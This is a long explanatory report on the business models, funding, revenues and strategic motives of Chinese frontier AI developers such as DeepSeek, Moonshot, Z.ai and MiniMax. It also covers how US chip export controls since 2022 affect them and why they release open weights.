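# Business models and strategic motives of Chinese frontier AI developers, and the effects of US export controls

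## Who are China's frontier AI developers, and what do US export controls deny them?

China's frontier AI developers are the Chinese companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best level available. The seven most prominent are the startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the listed companies Z.ai and MiniMax, and the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Their best models trail the best American ones by several months or more, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Many of the Chinese models are free to download. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips used to run such models and the machines that make those chips. In November 2026 it acted against remote use of American chips through data centres in other countries.

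Observers give three explanations for what these companies do: they want profit, they serve the goals of the Chinese state, or they are trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. These motives would lead to different responses to the controls. A company that wants profit might leave the frontier once chips become too expensive. One that serves the state can hope for state help, and one that wants AGI would accept great expense and trouble to get computing power.

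### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Fewer developers are at the frontier, and some have dropped out. The Chinese press used to speak of six AI "tigers", startups with very high valuations. One of them, 01.AI, stopped training large general models in mid-2024, and another, Baichuan, began cutting back at the end of that year to focus on health care (Caixin Global, *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways*, 2025). StepFun, a third tiger, still trains large general models, as do the larger companies Baidu and Huawei.

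DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and still runs it. In January 2025 its R1 model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, shocked investors so badly that the American chip company Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) quotes sources who said it then raised around 50 billion yuan, including some 20 billion from Liang himself, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion). By November a second round had lifted the valuation to about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion), according to *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026).

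Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi assistant and its underlying models. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted as a model learns. The company said that K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot is still private but has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which it reportedly hopes to complete in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for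 Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Z.ai and MiniMax both applied to list in Hong Kong in December 2025 and are now publicly traded. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI and traded as Knowledge Atlas, grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019. It makes the GLM models and sells mainly to businesses, including banks and hospitals. MiniMax, founded in Shanghai in 2021 by former employees of the AI company SenseTime, makes models for text, voice and video. Both companies' market valuations have been high but volatile. Jiang put Z.ai's value at US$95 billion in mid-June 2026, and China Money Network put it at about US$66 billion at the start of September.

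AI is one division of a much larger business at the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba, whose main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ByteDance, the private company behind the video app Douyin, runs the Doubao assistant, which had 172 million monthly users by December 2025. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models. It has been less prominent at the frontier, though in December 2025 it announced hiring a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist.

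Tencent has also invested in its competitors. It backs Moonshot, and it and funds linked to the battery maker CATL were the joint largest contributors to DeepSeek's second round. The startups are therefore "independent" only in the sense that no internet group controls them.

### Chips, models and the bill

Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is using the finished model to answer people. Both require compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, so a company short of compute has to choose between them. Moonshot ran into this limit after it released K3, and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to keep compute for those already paying, according to the Chinese business outlet LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026).

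A developer can let others use a model in two main ways. It can publish the model's parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download and run within the terms of a licence, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the model on its own machines and sell access through an API, which connects the customer's software to the model. A shop that uses a model to answer customers' emails might buy access this way, paying by the token, a small piece of text often shorter than a word.

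Whether a developer offers its model through an API or releases the weights affects who supplies the chips. Each API request uses compute that the developer must own or rent. A downloaded model runs on someone else's machines, so the developer spends almost nothing to serve it but earns nothing directly from it. This makes open weights attractive to companies that cannot buy all the chips they want.

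Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. An ice-cream stall that takes 10,000 yuan in July has annualised revenue of 120,000 yuan, even if it sells almost nothing in January. AI companies like to quote the figure because they are growing fast, but it can differ greatly from what they have earned. Z.ai reported revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026, or roughly US$24 million a month, then gave an annualised figure of US$1.6 billion for August, or about US$133 million a month. Sales may have grown more than fivefold, but LatePost pointed out that the abbreviation in use, ARR, can mean either yearly income from subscriptions that customers keep renewing or a projection from all recent income, including one-off projects. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had made clear which it meant.

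### What the controls act on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Most of them require the seller to apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse.

| Date | Measure | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment | Chip; machine |
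| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits, covers more types of equipment and adds 13 organisations to its Entity List | Chip; machine; named buyer |
| December 2024 | BIS extends the controls on chips and equipment, including some goods made outside the United States | Chip; machine |
| January 2025 | BIS adds Z.ai to the Entity List. It also issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which it decides in May not to enforce | Named buyer; chip |
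| April to July 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then says it will grant licences | Chip |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 case by case | Chip |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | Remote use |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip mainly by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Exporters need a licence for chips above a set score. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, the H800 after the 2022 rules and the H20 after the 2023 rules. How BIS reviews licence applications matters as much as the threshold. Until January 2026, it applied a presumption of denial to chips like the H200, so exporters could expect a refusal.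 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) still requires exporters to apply, but replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, subject to conditions.

Limits on chipmaking machines work more slowly. They hold back the Chinese factories that might produce substitute chips, but don't affect the chips that Chinese developers already have. The most advanced factories print circuits using extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC have to use older equipment and print the finest patterns in several passes. Chan explained that this ruins more chips and makes the good ones more expensive. The October 2023 rules also extended the licence requirements for chipmaking equipment beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries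 under US arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Organisations on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses, to buy US technology that others may be able to buy freely. The list is the only one of the export control tools that distinguishes between frontier developers. Z.ai is on it, whereas the performance limits on chips are the same for all seven developers.

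For a long time, these restrictions did not cover remote use. A Chinese developer could, for instance, rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without bringing any chips into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November rule should stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide compute above a set amount to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The interim final rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

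US policy has tightened over the four years, but with reversals. The government restricted the H20, then promised within about three months to allow its sale, and BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months. A developer planning a data centre in early 2025 could not have known which chips it would be able to buy by the end of the year.

Chan blamed the shortage of compute on a lack of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba, one of the richest of the seven, planned to spend just over US$53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about US$80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, most Chinese developers would have fewer chips than their American rivals because they could not afford as many.

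### Three motives and what each predicts

A company's founders, shareholders and employees may want different things, and in China the company also has to satisfy officials. Its motive here means the aim that best predicts its decisions, especially when two aims conflict.

Profit here means returns to shareholders, perhaps after years of losses. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and to have China make its own chips, but are not aiming for AGI. A developer serving state goals would therefore put effort into adoption and Chinese hardware. One pursuing AGI would put model capability first and treat customers and revenue as means to that end. A source told Jiang that Liang expressed this motive to investors in May 2026, saying DeepSeek had no interest in anything except improving the intelligence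 of its models.

| | Profit | Service to state goals | Building AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Prices above cost, or low prices now with a way to recover the loss later | Low prices for industries the state favours, even if losses continue | Enough income to pay for research, with little effort to earn more |
| Customers | Whoever pays best, in China or abroad | Government bodies, state-owned companies and priority industries | Few commitments; research comes first when compute is short |
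| Investors | Those who offer the highest price, usually with a stock market listing in view | State-backed investors who accept lower returns in exchange for influence | Patient backers who leave the founder in control |
| Chips | The best value for money, from any country | Chinese chips, even when they are worse or cost more | The most powerful chips for training, from any country and at almost any price |

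The predictions can be hard to apply, as DeepSeek's funding shows. Some had expected the Big Fund, a state semiconductor fund, to lead the June round, but Liang took the largest share himself. That looks like a founder protecting a research programme from outsiders. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the second round then brought in several powerful state-backed institutions. Their investment does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek had moved towards the state. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of a round whose investors together hold 17.3 per cent of the company, giving it a stake of roughly 1.3 per cent. Whatever its motive, a company might have accepted the same money simply because it needed to buy chips.

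The release of open weights is even harder to interpret, because any of the three motives could explain it. A business may give a model away to attract customers who later pay for hosting or support. Moonshot has been negotiating for a share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi on their clouds. The government has supported open release, which helps officials who want AI in every factory because manufacturers can adapt a free model on their own machines. Researchers pursuing AGI gain standing among their peers by releasing weights, and outside developers may improve on their work. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite pressure from competitors. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued loudly for closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025 after others had won users with theirs. Publishing weights is therefore almost no evidence of a company's motive.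 Better evidence would be whether the company withholds its strongest model once customers are willing to pay for it, or whether it keeps publishing after officials object.

Chip scarcity similarly makes it hard to infer developers' motives from their behavior. Chinese developers have worked hard on models that need less compute, and Chan thinks they did so largely out of necessity. Any company with too few chips would do the same. Likewise, a developer that runs its models on Huawei chips because it cannot get Nvidia's reveals nothing about its loyalty to Beijing. Its choice would be informative only if it could get either. The decision on the H200 in January 2026 was a chance to see what developers would buy if both governments let them.

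## What do these companies sell, and does it pay?

China's leading developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek all lose money. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho's October 2026 report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, summarised in *The finances of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, identifies five sources of revenue: consumer apps, API access, projects for companies and government bodies, licence fees, and indirect income through cloud computing and advertising.

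The companies' mix of sales is also evidence about their motives, since the customers who pay best may not be the ones the state favours.

### How much they earn

Epoch AI and the research firm Rhodium Group have both estimated the developers' annualised revenue. Epoch AI's figures are for September 2026 and appear in 张's article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Rhodium's figures are for various months from March to August and come from Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

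| Annualised revenue, US$ billion | Rhodium Group | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chinese total | 10.7 (with Kuaishou) | 11.0 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 |
| Anthropic | 65 | 65 |

The two Chinese totals are close partly by coincidence. Rhodium included Kuaishou, a video company that Epoch AI left out, but its estimate for DeepSeek was half of Epoch AI's. Neither total includes Tencent.

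Timing probably explains some of the differences. Z.ai's annualised revenue grew more than twentyfold between January and August, Bianews reported, so estimates made a few weeks apart could differ widely. DeepSeek's revenue is harder to estimate because the company is private. Rhodium and Epoch AI could both be right if its sales doubled over the summer. But Huxiu's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了* (2026), citing The Information, put DeepSeek's revenue from January to July at only about 475 million yuan, or US$71 million. At Rhodium's rate, DeepSeek would make US$42 million in a single month, more than half of that seven-month total. Huxiu may have written yuan instead of dollars by mistake. US$475 million over seven months would be about US$814 million a year, which lies between the two estimates.

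MiniMax's annualised figure, like Z.ai's, is far higher than its recent results. US$800 million a year is about US$67 million a month, but MiniMax's revenue averaged US$19 million a month in the first half of 2026.

For Alibaba and ByteDance, the estimates mainly cover what customers pay to use models on their clouds, and leave out most of the money they make from AI elsewhere. Alibaba's sales of "AI-related products" came to US$1.82 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or US$7.3 billion annualised, three times its figure in the table. Using the annualised figure would raise Epoch AI's Chinese total to about US$16 billion, or 15 per cent of the two American companies' revenue. That would probably overstate the Chinese share, since Alibaba also rents computing power to other companies, including AI startups.

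### Consumer apps

Among Chinese chatbots, Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's assistant about 170 million and DeepSeek's about 130 million, according to figures 张 cites from the data company QuestMobile. Most people use them for free. The developers hope that some users will pay for extra features, or that advertisers will pay to reach the rest.

MiniMax reported that its apps, including the Hailuo video generator and the companion app Talkie, averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.77 million of them paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7 per cent, so nearly all their revenue went on delivering the service. Advertising on Talkie brought in about a fifth of the company's total revenue.

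About 6 per cent of MiniMax's users paid, compared with about 5 per cent of ChatGPT users in 2025. Prices differ more. Hailuo's standard plan costs as little as 55 yuan and Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan, while ChatGPT Plus starts at US$20, or about 134 yuan. MiniMax earned most of its money abroad, so its figures are weak evidence about Chinese consumers.

In May 2026, a price list for subscriptions to ByteDance's Doubao appeared on Apple's App Store. The professional version cost 9,488 yuan a year, well below the US$200 a month that American companies charge for their top plans, but the price caused an outcry. Huxiu reported that Doubao lost about 6 million monthly users that month. Although this was less than 2 per cent of its audience, ByteDance cut the price to 5,088 yuan and twice gave everyone 30 free days.

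Huxiu argues that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay because Chinese internet companies spent twenty years giving services away and selling advertisements, while Western customers got used to paying for software in the days of Windows and Office. A column in the Deccan Herald put the top ten Chinese chatbots' combined revenue from Apple's app store at just US$1 million in the year to May 2025. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese consumers and businesses do pay to generate video.

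### API access and the price war

A company selling API access earns the difference between its price per token and the cost of inference, which is mostly chips, electricity and data centre space. DeepSeek's V4-Flash model costs US$0.14 per million tokens of input. At that price, a shop would pay US$1.40 to have it read 10,000 customer emails of 1,000 tokens each, plus a charge for any replies. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026) reports a comparison by Rhodium in which a standard task cost between US$0.04 and US$0.50 on most leading Chinese models and between US$2 and US$4 on the most powerful Claude models.

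The average API price on Chinese public clouds has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. Many models are about equally good and customers can easily switch between them, so developers compete on price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes cuts of up to 99 per cent over roughly the six months to November 2026. Some developers now also charge less at off-peak times of day.

Inference has also become cheaper, so developers can cut prices without necessarily losing money. Many models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and developers save the results of processing text that customers send repeatedly. Despite its low prices, DeepSeek had an API gross margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information, as reported by Huxiu. Epoch AI estimates a margin of 70 to 80 per cent for DeepSeek's V4 models.

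DeepSeek is unusual, however. Z.ai's API margin was 18.9 per cent in 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's margin on API access and other services for companies appears to have fallen from 69.4 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, sales of these services were US$73.9 million, eight times as much as a year earlier, but MiniMax's gross profit from everything it sold was only US$20.8 million. The margin on these services therefore cannot have been above 28 per cent unless MiniMax was selling its consumer apps below cost.

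Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent in February 2026, and its average API price doubled in the first half of the year. Even so, by the end of August its platform was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that other leading developers were following with higher prices and paid licences by August.

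Z.ai raised its prices while demand exceeded its supply of compute, so the increases don't prove that customers would pay as much once supply catches up. Other companies can also host a developer's open models and undercut its prices. Still, a company whose main aim was to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry would have been reluctant to double its prices.

### Enterprise and government projects

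Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, often to keep their data in-house. The developer installs and adapts the model and charges for the project. Huxiu calls this the industry's largest source of revenue. The voice and AI company iFlytek leads this market, and in one survey of public tenders it was the only supplier to have won more than a hundred.

Z.ai used to depend on deploying models on customers' premises. This brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, 73.7 per cent of its revenue, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. (Z.ai traded under the Knowledge Atlas name until July 2026.) Its customers included government bodies and state-owned companies. For example, it worked with Hangzhou's city investment group to build models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance.

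The gross margin on these projects was 48.8 per cent, down from 66.0 per cent in 2024. Z.ai does not have to supply the chips that run the finished model, but every customer needs installation, adjustment and support. These costs rose quickly, and Z.ai attributed the lower margin to the extra resources it had put into meeting customers' needs.

Alibaba and ByteDance do similar work. In May 2026 Alibaba's cloud division began training medical imaging and research models with Tongji Hospital. ByteDance's cloud division has developed financial models with an investment bank. Both companies already sell cloud services to many businesses, so a project may lead to further sales in a way it can't for a small startup.

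### Licence fees

Moonshot is trying to charge companies that host its open-weight models. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models and has annualised revenue above US$20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot has been seeking up to 30 per cent of K3 revenue in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If one of them sold US$100 million of K3 access, Moonshot could receive up to US$30 million, almost all of it gross profit because the host would supply the chips.

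Nobody yet knows how much of this money Moonshot can collect. US copyright law generally requires a human author, and it's unclear whether the law protects parameters that a machine produced through training. Moonshot would also have to find out which companies were selling access to K3 and how much they earned. Companies that use the model only internally owe nothing under these terms.

In October 2026 Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and agreed to share the revenue with Z.ai. The companies have not disclosed the percentage.

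### Cloud computing and advertising

For an internet company, a model can pay for itself by increasing sales of something else. Alibaba gives Qwen away, and some of the businesses that adopt it rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing division had revenue of US$7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent from a year earlier. The division's profit before interest, tax and amortisation was 5.6 billion yuan, or about 12 per cent of revenue. This margin is calculated after deducting many running costs that a gross margin leaves out. Even with this profit, the division may not have brought in enough cash to pay for building data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of the year, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

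ByteDance profits from AI through advertising. Its Seedance model has made it much cheaper to produce micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes. Producers released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025, and AI generated more than 95 per cent of the new ones. Producers buy advertisements on Douyin to attract viewers. According to an industry source, makers of AI dramas spent about 120 million yuan on ByteDance's platforms on peak days. This spending does not count as model revenue in the Epoch AI table, and it is impossible to say how much of it ByteDance would have earned without Seedance.

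ByteDance earned little from selling access to its models before 2026. Its cloud division handled 49.5 per cent of the tokens processed by models on China's public clouds in 2025, but earned about US$221 million in revenue from them. It has since raised its 2026 target to US$4 billion. ByteDance could afford to wait for revenue to grow, while a startup in the same position would have been in serious trouble.

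### Foreign customers

Low prices at home make foreign customers attractive. MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, down from 71.8 per cent a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The share fell because sales in mainland China grew faster than sales abroad. Mainland sales rose more than fivefold to US$45.7 million, while foreign sales more than tripled to US$70.8 million. Some Chinese customers are evidently willing to pay, despite a general reluctance.

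Z.ai reports users in 218 countries and regions. It has also begun selling foreign governments "sovereign AI", its term for national systems built on its models.

Smaller Chinese companies that make AI apps depend even more on sales abroad. Unique Research and Tech Buzz China estimated in 2025 that 19 of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps made most of their money overseas, according to ForkLog. The most successful company, Glority, makes an app that identifies plants. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) described overseas expansion as these companies' default strategy. Most of them do not train frontier models, but the frontier developers face the same domestic market.

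A company seeking profit would likely sell to foreign customers. Such sales are weaker evidence against the AGI motive, because a lab with large research bills would also look for customers willing to pay more.

### Losses at Z.ai and MiniMax

Only two of the startups, Z.ai and MiniMax, publish accounts. In the table, Z.ai's 2025 figures are audited and MiniMax's half-year figures are unaudited. Rhodium estimated Z.ai's margin for the first half of 2026, and Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* reported Z.ai's other results for that half. MiniMax's 2025 figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

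| | Revenue | Gross margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2025 | 724 million yuan | 41.0% | 4.72 billion yuan |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | about 26% | 2.07 billion yuan |
| MiniMax, 2025 | US$79 million | 25.4% | US$1.87 billion (before tax) |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | US$117 million | 17.9% | US$358 million |

Research is by far the largest operating expense. Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan on it in 2025, more than four times its revenue, and another 2.13 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. MiniMax spent US$297 million in the same six months, about two and a half times its revenue. Gross profit covered about an eighth of Z.ai's research spending and a fourteenth of MiniMax's.

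MiniMax would have had an operating loss in the first half of 2026 even if it had spent nothing on research. Its gross profit was US$21 million, while its marketing and administration cost US$57 million.

The reported losses can also mislead because they include changes in the value of investors' shares. Before MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, its investors held preferred shares that counted as debt under accounting rules. When the company became more valuable, this debt grew and MiniMax had to record a loss, although it had paid nobody. The loss on these shares came to US$254 million in the first half of 2025. The shares became ordinary ones at the listing, so MiniMax's total reported loss fell by 11 per cent in the first half of 2026. Excluding such items and the cost of paying staff in shares, its loss more than doubled, from US$139 million to US$293 million. Z.ai's reported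 loss also fell, by 12 per cent, while its adjusted loss grew by 12 per cent to 1.96 billion yuan.

Margins have also not risen steadily as the companies have grown. MiniMax's latest gross margin was up from 12.1 per cent a year earlier, as the company pointed out, but down by nearly half from the roughly 34 per cent that its full-year and half-year accounts together imply for the second half of 2025.

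Huxiu reported that the industry generally expects the leading Chinese developers to break even between 2028 and 2030. Their willingness to lose money for that long doesn't by itself show whether they are confident of making a fortune later or care more about the research.

### Why did Z.ai turn away from its most profitable work?

On-premise deployment's share of Z.ai's revenue fell from 73.7 per cent in 2025 to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. API sales took its place, despite a much lower margin. This seems an odd choice for a company that wants profit.

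A company's overall gross margin is the average of its businesses' gross margins, weighted by revenue. The table starts with Z.ai's 2025 results, then changes the sales mix, and finally uses the higher API margin from 2026.

| | Contribution from API sales | Contribution from on-premise work | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 results | 26.3% × 18.9% = 5.0% | 73.7% × 48.8% = 36.0% | 41.0% |
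| 2026 mix, 2025 margins | 86.5% × 18.9% = 16.3% | 13.5% × 48.8% = 6.6% | 22.9% |
| 2026 mix, 2026 API margin | 86.5% × 24.6% = 21.3% | 13.5% × 48.8% = 6.6% | 27.9% |

The change in what Z.ai sold would, on its own, have cut its overall margin by 18 percentage points, while higher margins on API sales added back 5 points. Together, these changes would give a margin of 27.9 per cent, slightly above Rhodium's estimate of about 26 per cent. If that estimate is right, the margin for on-premise work must have fallen again, to around 35 per cent.

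Z.ai's gross profit per month rose by about two thirds between 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though its margin fell sharply, because sales grew more than enough to make up for it. Gross profit on API sales was 36 million yuan in all of 2025 and about 203 million yuan in the first six months of 2026. On-premise work added perhaps 45 million yuan in those six months, bringing the total to about 248 million yuan, compared with 297 million yuan for all of 2025.

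The fall in the on-premise share of revenue also overstates Z.ai's retreat from that business. On-premise revenue was about 129 million yuan in the first half of 2026, down from roughly 162 million yuan a year earlier. Even if it had held steady, its share would have dropped to about 16 per cent because API sales grew so much. Within the on-premise business, revenue from agents, which carry out tasks for companies, quadrupled, while revenue from installing general-purpose models fell by more than half.

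Z.ai told investors that the costs of delivering and maintaining these projects were hard to reduce, which limited the benefits of growth. This is plausible, because each new installation still needs engineers, while an API lets the same model serve thousands of customers. Z.ai also had good reason to prefer sales that could grow quickly, because investors were valuing it at about 46 times its annualised revenue, by Rhodium's calculation. But its choice may not have been completely free, because the margin on its projects was already falling and customers may have wanted fewer of them.

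The shift makes it unlikely that Z.ai's main motive is to serve the state. Public bodies and state-owned companies were important customers for its on-premise work, and Z.ai let that business shrink while it doubled its API prices. Officials might not object, since API customers also spread AI through the economy, but a company that put the state first would have had little reason to make the change.

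The AGI motive is harder to rule out. In its annual results, Z.ai described itself as a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" and said that AGI's commercial value equals the highest level of intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens consumed. That formula makes selling tokens part of the mission, which also serves Z.ai's commercial interests. But API customers use compute that Z.ai could otherwise spend on research, whereas on-premise customers run the model on their own machines. If Z.ai had cared only about research, it would have had a reason to keep the on-premise projects when compute became scarce. Its choice better fits a company pursuing commercial growth, although growth may also help it raise money for its next model.

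## Why do companies that need revenue give their models away?

Z.ai turned towards API sales in 2026, yet it has kept publishing the weights of models it sells through its API. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish the weights of models they sell, though both have large research costs. Other companies can then sell access to the same models, often for less.

Customers rarely stop paying altogether once the weights are public, because the best models are too large for most of them to run. Running Kimi K3 at full strength takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). The smaller GLM-5 still needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face. So most users pay a host, a company that runs the model for them, which need not be the developer.

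### GLM-5.3 Flash

OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one connection and choose which host runs them. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai listed its GLM-5.3 Flash model there at half price and released the weights at the same time. Programmers already liked the model, which Z.ai had previewed anonymously as Ox Alpha (Fortune, 2026). Other hosts offered it within hours. Their number reached 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, and eight of the 26 charged less than Z.ai.

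In those 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent, while total use rose 17 per cent, according to Epoch AI data reported by 张. The table sets total use at release to 100.

| | At release | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | 100 | 117 |
| Z.ai's share | 88% | 22% |
| Z.ai's volume | 88 | 25.7 |
| Other hosts' volume | 12 | 91.3 |

Z.ai's volume fell about 70 per cent, from 88 to 25.7, while the other hosts' volume rose more than sevenfold. With Z.ai's share of the market at 22 per cent, total use would have had to quadruple for it to process as many tokens as it had at the start.

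*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash processed 12.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, 26 per cent more than the week before. If Z.ai was still processing 22 per cent of those tokens, it handled about 2.7 trillion that week. At its list price of US$0.15 per million input tokens, that would bring in about US$400,000 a week, or US$21 million a year, which is close to 1 per cent of the annualised revenue Z.ai gave for August. The true figure could be higher or lower, since output tokens cost more and repeated input usually costs less.

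Developers probably lose customers more slowly elsewhere than on OpenRouter, where buyers can change host without rewriting their software. Z.ai also sells coding subscriptions directly. It was short of compute at the time, so when other hosts took on some of the demand for its models, it may have used some of the freed chips to serve customers who paid more.

DeepSeek seems to keep an even smaller share of what customers spend on its models, about 8 per cent by Epoch AI's estimate. That figure probably describes a part of the market where prices are easy to see, such as OpenRouter. It can hardly be true of all DeepSeek's sales, because if the company's annualised revenue is US$1 billion, customers would be spending US$12.5 billion a year on its models, more than the combined revenue of the six Chinese developers in Epoch AI's table.

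DeepSeek may not mind much. Epoch AI also estimated that the company uses more than 70 per cent of its compute for training, so it would struggle to serve all those customers itself.

### What a developer gets in return

Foreign customers are often reluctant to send their data to a Chinese company. The Economist's *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* noted that several US state governments have banned DeepSeek from official computer networks. Open weights let a business use Moonshot's Kimi through an American host without sending Moonshot any data. But an expert quoted by Scientific American warned that nobody can fully examine what is in such a model, and that it might still send data home.

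Chinese developers have gained users abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that their models handled 57 per cent of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter in one week in July 2026, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level work". Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries reached their first majority in August on a similar service run by the web company Vercel, with 56 per cent of tokens. Over the year to November, seven Chinese developers accounted for 83 per cent of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

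However, these marketplaces attract programmers who shop around. Of the payments company Ramp's customers that spend money on AI, only 6.1 per cent paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January.

It's less clear how developers earn money from these users. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, as saying in August 2025 that releasing weights did not help Moonshot improve its base model but did help it find customers. A startup could build a specialised legal agent on Kimi K2, for example. Chan told Scientific American that Moonshot can also keep selling API access and subscriptions after others begin hosting a model.

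Others put more weight on outside improvements. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, compared Chinese developers to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's releases. This sharing may well explain why the group as a whole has progressed so cheaply, but it gives any one company little reason to publish, since a company can read its rivals' work and keep its own secret.

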